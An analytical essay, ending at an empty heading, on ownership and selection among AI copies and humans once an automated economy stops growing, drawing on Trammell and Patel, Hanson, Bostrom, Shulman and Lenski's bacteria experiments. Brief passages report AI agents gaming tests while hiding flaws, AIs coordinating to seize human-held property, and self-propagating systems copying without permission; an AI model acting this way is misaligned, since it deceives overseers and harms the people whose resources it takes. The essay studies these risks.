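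The computer scientist Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, was also unsure that the advantage would occur only once. He added that even one loss might waste much of the future's value if people would, on reflection, have wanted to give the long term more weight. Christiano replied that he was worried about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time. In the example, such people would give away their titles for nothing and so lose them faster than by overspending.

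The tax could offset permanent overspending if it were also permanent. In the example, a small levy of 2.5 per cent on the other owners' rent would raise 200 a year, which is what the humans overspend, so nobody would need to sell anything. But the tax needs majority support, and if political power follows property, humans who overspend can lose that majority. Humans who began with 80 per cent of the resource and spent a tenth more than their rent each year, at a 2 per cent yield, would own less than half after about 235 years.

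### The most patient owners

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel make a much stronger claim about patience. They argue that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when machines replace human labour, or to their heirs, and in particular to those who save most.

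Trammell and Patel start from *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A workshop with more hammers than workers gains little from another hammer, so accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages, which limited the effect on inequality. Robots that can work without people would remove this limit. If owners then all paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved the same fraction and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a very high level. If the richest kept saving more and earning higher returns, it would keep growing.

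The essay gives some reasons to expect unequal returns. In the United States, private firms held 8 per cent of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now, and small investors can rarely buy into them. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in houses, and most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, which would be of little use to a robot factory. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and the pasture might be the better asset at saturation. Trammell and Patel put the income from natural resources at about 5 per cent of the world total and presume that it would reach 100 per cent if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories.

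The models also imply that the long-run winners will invest close to the Kelly rule, which sets the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For example, if an owner can repeatedly bet at even odds with a 60 per cent chance of winning, the rule prescribes staking a fifth of their wealth, which in the long run adds about 2 per cent per bet. An owner who stakes half loses about 3 per cent per bet in the long run, even though every bet is favourable, because each loss halves their wealth while each win adds only half. Bets like this would be harder to find at saturation, where total wealth is constant and one owner's winnings are another's losses.

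Trammell and Patel's claim is about a growing economy, so it has to be adapted to one that has stopped growing. Suppose that rent is constant and is the owners' only income. At first, half the titles belong to patient owners, who each year spend 1 per cent of their titles' value, and half to impatient owners, who spend 3 per cent. Because total spending must equal total rent, the yield starts at the average, 2 per cent. The impatient owners spend more than they receive, so they sell titles to the patient ones. As the patient owners' share grows, the yield falls towards 1 per cent, and the impatient owners' shortfall grows relative to what they own. They hold a tenth of the titles after about 110 years and a hundredth after about 230. The mathematician Frank Ramsey reached a similar conclusion in 1928, that in a settled economy the thriftiest families would end up with all the wealth.

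So the claim still holds after growth ends, but owners can avoid the outcome much more easily. While an economy of machines grows by 10 per cent a year, someone who spends all the income from their machines stays equally rich but loses half their share in seven years. To keep their share, they must reinvest as much as everybody else does. Once growth has stopped, an owner can spend all their rent and keep their share for good, as long as they don't sell.

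Trammell and Patel expect people to see the danger and invest more in ways to bind their descendants, such as family trusts that limit what heirs may spend. Families that squandered a fortune could once rebuild it by working, but in a fully automated economy neither the spender nor the heirs could ever recover. Trammell and Patel also suggest that governments may have to cap spending, so that people do not use up the assets on which their heirs will always depend. If governments capped inequality instead, the future would belong to the families with the most children, since an extra child would no longer mean a smaller income for each.

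### Limits to accumulation

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would keep accumulating. He points out that investors add machines only while the return covers wear and obsolescence plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. AI hardware may lose 30 per cent of its value a year, so for accumulation to continue indefinitely, the return would have to stay above about 33 per cent however much capital there was. If production needs land, each additional machine eventually adds less, and accumulation stops at a finite level. The owners of capital might then receive 70 or 80 per cent of income rather than all of it.

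Albrecht is right, almost by definition, that accumulation stops at saturation, and Korinek and Suh found the same in their model with a scarce resource. But a limit on the total amount of capital doesn't limit the fraction one owner can hold. For simplicity, Albrecht considers only the split between workers and owners and assumes that all savers require the same reward for waiting. The two groups in the example require different rewards, which is enough to concentrate ownership even after total capital stops growing.

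Albrecht's argument about taxes also changes when the workers are copies. He holds that a tax on capital falls on wages, because savers build fewer machines until their after-tax return recovers. But a copy's wage cannot stay below its running cost, so the number of copies adjusts instead. If a tax on hardware raised the running cost from 1 to 1.1, the economy would support about 8,260 copies, total rent would fall from 10,000 to about 9,090, and the humans' part of it would fall from 2,000 to about 1,820. Landowners, including humans, would bear the burden. A tax on rent would not change the number of copies. Trammell and Patel favour taxing land and natural resources for a similar reason, since a tax cannot reduce the amount of land or drive it abroad, but they note that such a tax cannot raise more than the resources earn.

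### Agents that accumulate for its own sake

Digital owners might be less patient than human ones. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to an emulation that runs faster than a human, so it would have less reason to save if its values were otherwise the same. An emulation that lives ten years for each calendar year, and wants a return of 1 per cent for each year it lives, would need about 10 per cent per calendar year. If its titles yielded only 2 per cent, it would sell them, and slow, long-lived humans might be the natural buyers.

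This protection lasts only if no digital owner is more patient than the humans. In a 2026 interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, Patel asked why selection would not produce such owners, since things that grow become more common. An AI, or a firm run by AIs, that prefers more computing power to human company would save more and come to own more, and its preferences would determine what the economy made. Patel thinks a few such agents would be enough. He gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could spend his Meta wealth on himself but leaves most of it in the company to build data centres.

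Trammell likewise reasoned that if one person is satisfied once comfortable and another wants to explore the universe, the second will save more and in the long run hold most of the wealth. A desire for political or religious influence, or a belief that it is good to create as many happy beings as possible, could have the same effect.

Imas objected that most preferences do not work this way. People eventually have enough of most things, they accumulate partly to win the admiration of their peers, and the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Patel replied that the industrialists gave their money away or left it to less careful children because they were going to die. Trammell added that some people have always wanted to accumulate endlessly, and that only spending by heirs and foundations kept their fortunes from taking over the economy. Imas conceded that someone with an intrinsic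 preference for accumulation would behave as Patel described, and he had no answer to the possibility that a few such owners might be enough.

When output is constant, Patel's conclusion also depends on other owners being willing to sell. An owner with 1 per cent of the titles who reinvested all its rent at a 2 per cent yield would hold half of them in about 200 years, but only if others kept selling at the same price. When few owners want to sell, the buyer's own purchases push the price up and the yield down. If the owners of 15 per cent of the titles refused to sell at any price, the buyer could never hold more than 85 per cent. The buyer's death also matters less, because a trust can hold titles for as long as courts enforce it.

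### Whether human titles would survive

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but thinks the premises are absurd. He lists several that they leave unstated: humans remain the main owners of capital, they invest sensibly in a world they no longer understand, and courts respect property claims of any size forever. If the law lets AIs own capital, he argues, the best returns will go to the AIs that someone has set to pursue them, and those AIs will end up with all the capital. If the law forbids AIs from owning capital, they will have trouble trading at all. He also expects that AIs that owned property would at some point coordinate to seize what humans held while respecting each other's claims.

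Zvi's point about returns is strongest before saturation, when new firms and new kinds of capital keep appearing and an owner can fall behind by holding the wrong ones. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expected the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero because AIs would have better information about what to hold. Patel said in the interview that before index funds it was very hard for a family to own a slice of the whole economy, which helps to explain why the Rockefellers don't own much more of it today. Trammell was less worried. Private companies make up well under 20 per cent of the market value of American companies, excluding the smallest, and he guesses that owning a slice of everything will become easier.

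Once technology has stopped improving, holding a share of everything is simple, because new inventions no longer change which resource is fixed. Owners who reach that point with a fifth of the land and energy don't have to outguess other investors. They still need a court or a force that will defend their title, and the objections about seizure apply equally to them.

### Resources that agents absorb

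Agents could also use up resources that humans own without buying or seizing any titles. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this possibility. In their model companies deploy more AI agents than people can check. Some of the unchecked agents pursue a measurable target in a way that nobody intended, such as software that passes every test and hides a flaw. They consume real electricity and hardware while they produce what the three economists call counterfeit utility. The wasted activity is

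X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)L,

where L is the amount of work that agents do, v is the fraction that people can verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agents' goals match what people want. The model subtracts X from output, alongside human consumption and the wear on machines, and whatever remains adds to the capital stock.

At saturation nothing remains to add, so every unit that goes to X comes out of consumption. In the worked economy, with 10,000 copies, v at 0.7 and τ at 0.8, the equation gives 600 copies' worth of wasted work, or 600 units a year at a running cost of 1. If owners bear the loss in proportion to their titles, the humans lose 120 units and have 1,880 to spend, although they still hold title to 20 per cent of the land. With τ at zero, the waste would be 3,000 units and the humans would have 1,400 to spend.

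In the model, τ falls whenever people put too little effort into safety to offset the gap between what agents can do and what humans can check. Catalini and colleagues worry mostly about growth, because more computing power widens that gap. But in their equation the drift depends on the size of the gap, so τ can keep falling after the gap stops widening. With a net loss of 0.002 a year, τ would fall from 0.8 to zero in 400 years. That rate is invented, because the paper derives the directions of change and doesn't measure the rates. More spending on verification could stop the drift, but at constant output that spending would come out of somebody's consumption.

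Whether the absorbed resources count as a loss depends on a value judgment, which Catalini and colleagues represent with a number λ between 0 and 1. The choice of λ does not change the 1,400 that the humans in the example have to live on. At zero, AI is only a tool and X is waste, which they call the parasite view. At one, AI systems are humanity's descendants, and what they consume counts as much as what humans consume. On that successor view, it would be acceptable for human consumption to fall to nothing if the agents' lives were good enough.

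## Theories of selection among lineages in a full world

In the example economy, the number of copies stops growing at 10,000, but operators can still replace copies of one lineage with copies of another. Biologists describe such changes with the replicator equation, which applies whether a population is constant or growing.

### The replicator equation

Suppose a lineage's numbers grow at a rate g, which is the number of copies started minus the number ended, per copy and per unit of time. Let x be the lineage's share of all copies, and let ḡ be the growth rate of the whole population, which is the average of all the lineages' rates weighted by their shares. The share is the lineage's number divided by the total, so it changes at the difference between the two growth rates:

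dx/dt = x·(g − ḡ).

When the total is constant, ḡ is zero and the equation becomes dx/dt = x·g. A lineage that grows by 1 per cent still gains share, because the other lineages together lose as many copies as it gains.

Small advantages in copying compound over many cycles. Suppose operators replace every copy once per cycle, and each copy in one lineage leaves 1 per cent more successors than a copy in any other. The ratio of that lineage's population to the rest then rises by 1 per cent per cycle. For the lineage to grow from 1 per cent of all copies to 99 per cent, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 920 cycles.

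| Advantage per cycle | Cycles to go from 1% to 99% | Time at one cycle a day | Time at 25 years a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 96 | about 3 months | about 2,400 years |
| 1% | about 920 | 2.5 years | about 23,000 years |
| 0.1% | about 9,200 | 25 years | about 230,000 years |
| 0.01% | about 92,000 | 250 years | about 2.3 million years |

If humans only replace themselves, their g is zero. Once the total headcount is also constant, the human share of it stops falling, as it did in the worked economy.

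The equation also describes property if x is an owner's share of the titles and g is the growth rate of that owner's holding. The humans who overspent their rent had a g of −e·y, while an owner who neither buys nor sells has a g of zero. Selection can therefore reduce human ownership after saturation only if the humans' own growth rate falls below zero.

### A lineage that costs less to run

Suppose again that one lineage costs 0.9 a year to run while the others cost 1. Investors add copies only of the cheaper lineage, because only those copies earn a surplus at a wage of 1. Each added copy pushes the wage slightly below 1, so a copy of another lineage no longer earns enough to cover its cost, and its operator stops running it. The total stays at about 10,000 copies, but the cheaper lineage's share grows. If that lineage starts with 100 copies and grows by 5 per cent a year, it fills all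 10,000 places in about 94 years. Lenders who notice the surplus could make this much faster.

Once the last of the more expensive copies has gone, the wage falls until it reaches 0.9, when there are 12,346 copies. Output has risen from 20,000 to 22,222 and total rent from 10,000 to 11,111. The 100 humans still own 20 per cent of the resource, so the competition that eliminated the more expensive copies has raised their income from 2,000 to 2,222 in rent. Their share of the headcount has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

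A lineage that loses its place in the labour market can survive for as long as it holds titles to the resource. A holding of 1 per cent now earns 111 a year, enough to cover the losses of about 1,100 copies of an older lineage that each lose 0.1 a year.

### Whether cost-cutting is unfinished growth

The cheaper lineage raised output by 11 per cent, so the economy had not yet reached saturation. By definition, technology stops improving at saturation, and doing the same work for less is an improvement in technology. The last stage of growth is therefore one in which lineages that are cheaper to run displace the others, and it ends when nobody can find a cheaper variant.

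But this last stage could be very long. Suppose the only saving left is a hundredth of a per cent. Output would rise by about a hundredth of a per cent, too little to show up in economic statistics, yet the lineage with the saving could eventually displace all the others. Workers could therefore continue to be replaced after growth appears to have stopped.

Some savings might also come from changing what copies want rather than the hardware they run on. Hanson expected selection to remove what he called "frills", consumption that does not add proportionally to long-term productivity. A lineage that needs less leisure costs less per unit of work, as does one that runs on a better chip. Engineers could reach the limits of chip design long before anyone had tried every temperament.

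Even when no cheaper variant remains and every surviving lineage costs the same, chance can still change their shares. Suppose that in each cycle, the operator of each of the 10,000 machines duplicates a random copy from the previous cycle. Some lineages will leave no successors and disappear permanently. A standard result in population genetics is that after about twice as many cycles as there are copies, every copy descends from a single original. That would be 20,000 cycles, or 55 years at one a day. With ten billion copies it would take about 55 million years, so independent accidents hardly matter in a large population. Events that hit a whole lineage at once, such as the discovery of a flaw that makes every operator drop it, would change the shares much faster.

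If titles changed hands purely by luck, the average human share would stay at 20 per cent. But a group that lost its last title could not win any back. After a long enough time, humans would have a one in five chance of owning everything and would otherwise own nothing.

Lineages also differ in how well they defend what they hold. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* imagines humanity's descendants a million years from now, spreading from star to star with technology that no longer improves and is available to almost everyone. Selection is intense at the leading edge of this expansion. Colonists who spend resources on luxuries fall behind, so nearly everyone at the front descends from those who spent least on them. After the front has moved on, conquering a settled star system takes far more resources than the conqueror would gain, so the first settlers can hold their systems indefinitely.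 The mix of types in a region then depends mostly on which travellers happened to leave settlers behind, and Hanson calls that mix somewhat arbitrary.

Hanson assumes without proof that defence has the advantage. He also says that local selection might eventually favour some kinds of settler over others, but does not pursue the point. He gives the whole set of assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of our descendants. If defence were expensive, every owner would have to pay for it, and those who preferred to spend the money on something else would lose their holdings first.

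### Selection for patience

Several economists have asked which attitudes to saving would spread if children inherited them. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, studied a model in which population size depends on people's choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that produce the most surviving descendants, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain. People also save as though a later generation's welfare counted as much as their own.

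Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that the people in Hansson and Stuart's model follow the golden rule, the rate of saving that gives the highest lasting level of consumption. He notes that developed Western countries save well below that rate. Either selection has not had time to produce such people, or the model leaves out something important, such as the risks Collins mentions that affect everybody at once.

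Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), derived a rate of discounting, which is the percentage by which people value a benefit less for each year they have to wait. He looked for the preferences that no inherited change could improve on. Consider a mother who gives something up so that her daughter will benefit a generation later. A daughter shares half her mother's genes, so the benefit has to be twice as large as the sacrifice for the mother's genes to break even. In Rogers's formula,

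discount rate = −ln(r)/τ + ρ,

where r is the relatedness of giver and receiver, τ is the delay in years and ρ is the rate of population growth. With r at one half, τ at 28.9 years and no population growth, the rate is about 2.4 per cent a year, close to long-run interest rates.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, accepted Rogers's basic insight about how selection shapes preferences but concluded that the figure of about 2 per cent does not follow from the theory. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, illustrate one difficulty. The formula gives 2.8 per cent for a mother of 25 who invests in a newborn and 2.3 per cent for a mother of 30, but the interest rate cannot be both. In their own model, sexual reproduction may well make people more patient, not less.

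The dispute matters little for copies because it concerns sexual reproduction. A copy carries everything the original has, so its relatedness to the original, r, is 1. The logarithm of r is then zero, and Rogers's formula reduces to the rate of population growth, which is also zero at saturation. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* likewise finds that in a single-sex population, passing resources between generations yields an interest rate equal to population growth. Robson and colleagues add the death rate, since an individual who may not survive has reason to take benefits early. If 1 per cent of copies ended each year, a copy saving for itself would discount at 1 per cent a year. But if its property passed to another copy of the same lineage when it ended, it would discount only for dangers to the whole lineage or to that property.

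These studies did not consider digital agents, so applying their results on asexual animals to copies is an inference. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, similarly thought that a 1992 paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley on selection among investors pointed to a future of patient, risk-averse asexual agents. The investors who prevailed in Blume and Easley's model were as patient as possible, valued wealth logarithmically (in line with the Kelly rule), and had beliefs closest to the truth.

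Owners like these would push the rental yield towards zero, which would slow the loss of share for humans who overspend. At a yield of 0.1 per cent, humans who spent 10 per cent more than their rental income would take about 6,900 years to lose half their share, against 350 years at a yield of 2 per cent. But at the lower yield a title would sell for a thousand years' rent, so heirs would be more tempted to sell everything and live lavishly for the rest of their lives.

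### Lineages that copy too little or too much

In 1994, Hanson was more specific about which preferences would spread among emulations. Because emulations buy their copies, he expected selection to favour values that give a lineage the highest long-term return across all its investments, including new copies, skills and rest. Lineages too reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a smaller share of both wealth and population. Lineages that copied excessively because they liked having many copies of themselves would grow in number at first but later lose both numbers and wealth.

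The worked economy shows how the second prediction comes about. Suppose a lineage owns 10 per cent of the resource and runs 14,400 copies whatever the wage. The wage falls to 0.83, copies that live on wages alone stop running, and for a time the lineage does all the work in the economy. It loses 2,400 a year on its copies and receives only 1,200 in rent, so it sells titles to the resource to cover the difference. At a yield of 2 per cent, it has sold everything after about 35 years. It can then no longer subsidise its copies, and the number of copies in the economy falls back to 10,000.

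Other owners benefit because the extra copies raise total rent from 10,000 to 12,000. The humans' rent rises from 2,000 to 2,400, and they can use the extra to buy some of the titles the lineage is selling. During those years humans make up their smallest share of the headcount, about 0.7 per cent, but their share of the resource may be rising.

Hanson's prediction about shy lineages depends on growth. While copies earn more than they cost, a shy lineage, which refuses to make them, gives up a profit. At saturation, the wage equals the running cost, so another copy earns no profit. A shy lineage that owns titles then loses no wealth by not copying itself, and the same is true of humans who never copy themselves.

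Hanson also expected attitudes to death to change. A new copy might have a small chance of earning a great deal and a large chance of running out of money and being evicted from its hardware. Some emulations would regard eviction as death and refuse to make such a copy. Others would see it as little worse than forgetting a party after too much to drink, and their lineages would take more of these risks. Lenders could speed up such changes by seeking out capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay.

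### Agents that spend on what they enjoy

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) feared that selection would remove everything that makes life worth living, even as society became richer and more complex. He described two ways this might happen.

In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, emulations start to outsource mental abilities they used to have. They rent arithmetic from one specialist program and language from another, and eventually pay a third to make their personal decisions. Those who keep their own abilities are less efficient, and competitors gradually replace them. The result could be a wealthy civilisation in which nothing is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only monotonous work, because any time spent on friendship, music or sport would put them at a disadvantage. Bostrom doesn't claim that either outcome is likely. He says that nobody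 has strong reasons for or against treating them as the default.

Bostrom doubts that display would preserve such pleasures the way it preserves the peacock's tail. Much animal display serves to attract mates, and agents that reproduce by copying have none. Lenders already learn more from a bank statement than from an expensive watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make showing off unnecessary. Displays can also be pure waste, as in the ceremonies where Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of North America competed by destroying their own wealth.

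Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" for agents that keep their consciousness and their pastimes. They might lose to their competitors either by running out of resources and dying out, or by surviving, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth kept falling. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the resources could have supported many more worthwhile lives.

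In the worked economy, suppose each eudaemonic copy spends 0.1 a year on music. It then costs 1.1 to run but earns a wage of 1, so copies without property die out. Together, 1,000 such copies need only 100 a year beyond their wages, which is the rent on 1 per cent of the resource. If they own that much, they can keep buying music indefinitely without any fall in their numbers or ownership share. Eudaemonic agents with enough property to cover their pleasures can therefore last as long as their titles to it hold.

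Bostrom gives three reasons why the titles might not last, none of which requires the economy to grow. Stronger competitors could steal them openly or get governments to pass unfair laws. The owners or their descendants could also stop being eudaemonic. Even if this happened slowly, the group would eventually disappear if more people left it than joined. Finally, many people might want eudaemonic life to exist in the far future, but each would leave others to pay for it.

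He also asks what would happen to people if technology and society stayed permanently as they are now. They would probably come to want more children or to reject birth control, because people with those attitudes would leave more descendants. Bostrom and Hanson both mention the Hutterites, a Christian group in North America, who averaged nine children to a family. If a group with families that large started as 1 per cent of a population in which everyone else had two children per couple, it would make up 99 per cent after about six generations, assuming every child survived and kept the parents' ways. That assumption is generous, but selection among humans could still be faster than in the table, because family sizes can differ by much more than 1 per cent.

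### Natural selection or breeding

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, has argued since 2023 that selection will favour AI systems over people. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. AI Safety Book, his textbook, states that AI development is likely to meet all three, because developers build many systems, base new ones on old ones, and keep the versions that succeed. According to Hendrycks, competition between companies and countries weakens safety measures, and the systems that spread most will be those that promote their own spread at others' expense, even if none of them intends harm.

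In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich are not convinced by this argument as it stands. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's scheme to point out that an evolutionary process can be more or less Darwinian. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry prefers to compare AI development to animal domestication. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers can likewise keep helpful systems and discard aggressive ones. He thinks this would hold even in a highly competitive AI race. But he grants in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in both software and living things.

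The domestication analogy is a good answer to the claim that copying must produce selfish agents, because a trait spreads only if whoever controls the copying allows it. But it gives no reason to expect humans to remain a large part of the population. A breeder who finds obedient agents profitable makes more of them, and in the worked economy, 10,000 docile copies reduce the human share of the headcount as much as 10,000 selfish ones.

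The analogy also implies that selection acts on the breeders instead of the agents. Owners who keep only the most profitable agents and reinvest the earnings grow richer relative to owners who keep less profitable agents because they like them. Once growth has ended, the latter can use rent to pay for the agents they like. Both sides of the argument depend on who decides which copies run. If agents could buy hardware and copy themselves without permission, there would be no breeder, and Hendrycks's conditions would apply to the agents directly.

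### Waiting until expansion ends

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, made an argument that greatly weakens Bostrom's fears about the colonisation of space. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start spreading through the universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people living rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts gain little advantage from this, because the Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast until nothing is left to claim, and only then start building happy lives.

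Waiting to create good lives would slow the Eudaimonians very little. An interstellar probe has to carry an enormous amount of data on navigation and manufacturing, and the instruction to create good lives later might enlarge that data by one part in a billion. Since most of a probe's mass is fuel, shielding and machinery, it might travel only a trillionth more slowly. The Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year while the Locusts covered ten billion light-years. Random differences in the spacing of stars matter more than this gap, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach and so ends the race. With unlimited space, even this small handicap would eventually decide it.

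Shulman also thinks that mutation, which supplies natural selection with new variants, would almost disappear. Computers can compare several stored copies and correct any differences. They can also check each new copy against a 256-bit fingerprint of the original, which a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10^77 of matching.

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that selection will favour values that promote expansion, but treats Shulman's argument as a good reason to think the effect may be weak. According to the post, selection within civilisations will probably matter more than selection between them, unless a civilisation fixes its values early. One commenter judged even selection within civilisations to be fairly weak, since it needs many different agents to compete for a long time, with the successful ones gaining influence.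 Another pointed out that delay does not help an agent who refuses to take a necessary step. If the most advanced technology required programs that suffer, civilisations that refused to create them would fall behind during the delay.

The same approach works for an owner on Earth. Someone who reinvests as much as the keenest savers until growth ends keeps their full share and can then live on the rent. Hanson accepted Shulman's reasoning but noted that the strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Most people also cannot put off consumption, because they have to live on what they earn now.

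Shulman writes mainly about the race for unclaimed resources and much less about what follows. Once the Eudaimonians begin to spend, a neighbour who goes on investing in weapons might take what they hold. A commenter on his post asked whether owners would have to spend everything on attack and defence. Shulman answered that the distances between stars are very large, but allowed that defence might interfere with plans to use energy slowly over trillions of years. On a single planet, without such distances, an owner would have to rely on courts, treaties or an army of its own, and keep paying for them after it had started to enjoy its wealth.

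Accurate copying preserves every lineage equally well, including any that already care only about multiplying. Bostrom assumes the original population would contain a few of these, because some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could. New variants can also arise without copying errors, because copies learn, take advice, install new abilities and combine parts of different minds. Bostrom doubts that anyone could foresee all the results. An operator could prevent this drift by restarting each copy from the original file every morning, but that would discard whatever the copy had learned. Bostrom thinks a society that banned experiment and change altogether would not be worth having.

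### When selection stops

Selection ends when every remaining lineage has the same growth rate. This could happen if one lineage displaces all the others and no new variants appear. Exact copying makes that more likely because it lets selection run to completion and adds no new variants.

Selection could also leave many lineages in place. If a lineage of lawyers crowds out a lineage of engineers, legal fees fall, engineers become scarce, and investors start copying engineers again. The shares settle where copies in both trades just cover their costs. Each lineage grows when it is rare and shrinks when it is common, so neither can take over. This balance lasts only while neither lineage can learn to do the other's work at a lower cost.

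Shares also stop changing if no copy is ever stopped. A lineage can take over a machine only if somebody stops the copy running on it. If every copy had a right to continue and enough income to do so, every term in the replicator equation would be zero. If only some digital minds had that right, selection would continue among the others.

Ownership lasts under different conditions. Property stays within a lineage if owners don't sell it, heirs don't divide it among outsiders, and courts or defences keep others from taking it. Bostrom doubts that these conditions would last long on their own. He thinks only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could keep changing the rewards so that the eudaemonic agents he values stay competitive. He also suggests that a war between efficient and eudaemonic agents need not end in the extinction of the eudaemonic ones. If advanced agents could irrevocably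 commit to an alliance, each side would bargain for allies, and some eudaemonic agents might get permanent protection from the winning side.

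## Experiments with replicators at a resource limit

Theories of selection predict that lineages can keep displacing one another after the total population stops growing. Experimenters have tested this on bacteria, RNA molecules and computer programs, with limits on food, time or memory. The replicators owned no property, so the results bear mainly on shares of headcount rather than wealth.

### Bacteria on a daily ration

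In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain, and researchers have kept them going for decades. Each day they move 0.1 ml of each culture, a hundredth of the total, into 9.9 ml of fresh medium containing about a quarter of a milligram of glucose. The bacteria multiply roughly a hundredfold on that glucose, which takes 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, they freeze a sample. The bacteria revive when thawed, so researchers can make a population compete against its own ancestors.

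To measure relative fitness, researchers mix equal volumes of evolved bacteria and a reference strain. A harmless genetic marker makes one kind form red colonies and the other white, so the researchers can count each kind before and after. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. If the evolved bacteria multiply 150-fold in a day and the reference strain 50-fold, their relative fitness is the ratio of the logarithms of those numbers, 1.28. In that day the evolved bacteria grow from half of the population to three quarters, while the total population still multiplies a hundredfold.

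By 2013 Michael Wiser, Lenski and a colleague had fitness measurements for 50,000 generations, and they fitted two curves to them. One curve levels off at a fitness of 1.70 relative to the ancestor. The other is a power law,

w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.095,

where w is fitness and t is the number of generations. It rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. The power law fitted better. When they used only the early data, it predicted the later measurements accurately, while the curve with a ceiling kept falling short.

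In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested both curves against data from another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions on the nine populations that the standard method could still handle, and estimated fitness rose in all nine in both intervals.

| Generations | Gain predicted with a ceiling | Gain predicted by the power law | Observed gain |
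|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

No finite experiment can prove that fitness has no ceiling, but the power law doesn't predict absurd fitness values. It predicts a fitness of about 2.25 after a million generations, which would take some 400 years. Lenski and colleagues note that even the values for millions of generations correspond to growth rates that some bacteria already reach.

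A 2 per cent gain in average fitness over 10,000 generations, or about four years, is slow, but a variant 2 per cent fitter than the rest would grow from 1 per cent of a flask to 99 per cent in about 660 generations, or 100 days. One lineage can therefore replace all the others while average fitness hardly changes. Copies near saturation are expected to show the same pattern.

Researchers disagree less about the slowdown than about its cause. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) examines epistasis, in which the effect of a mutation depends on which other mutations are present, and finds that a slowing curve alone is hardly enough to distinguish between rival explanations. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that fitness per generation, which Lenski's group uses, and fitness per daily cycle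 can rank the same two mutants in opposite orders. But as long as the reference strain is growing, both measures agree on which of two competitors is gaining on the other, so the finding that newer bacteria displace older ones does not depend on which one is used.

To see which lineages are rising and falling inside a flask, which average fitness doesn't show, researchers sequence DNA from the frozen samples and follow individual mutations. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) tracked 42 mutations through 20,000 generations of one population. *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations* (Good, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to whole genomes in all twelve populations, sampled every 500 generations.

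"Clonal interference" in the first title is competition between lineages that carry different useful mutations. A lineage can be fitter than everything that came before it and still disappear because another one improved more. The other phrase, "frequency-dependent interactions", covers balances like the one between the lawyers and engineers in the previous section, where each lineage does better when it is rare.

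One population got around the limit on its food by evolving the ability to eat citrate, which the laboratory adds to the medium for chemical reasons and which the ancestor couldn't use as food in these conditions. An economy that looked saturated might likewise contain an input that nobody had yet learned to use, and growth would resume for a while if somebody did.

The flask is a bad model of humans who do not copy themselves because the daily transfer discards 99 of every 100 cells regardless of ancestry. A strain that only maintained its numbers between transfers would shrink a hundredfold each day and soon vanish. Nothing removes humans at that rate in the worked economy. They would resemble the slow strain only if something kept clearing their places and the fastest copiers filled them.

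### RNA that shed its genes

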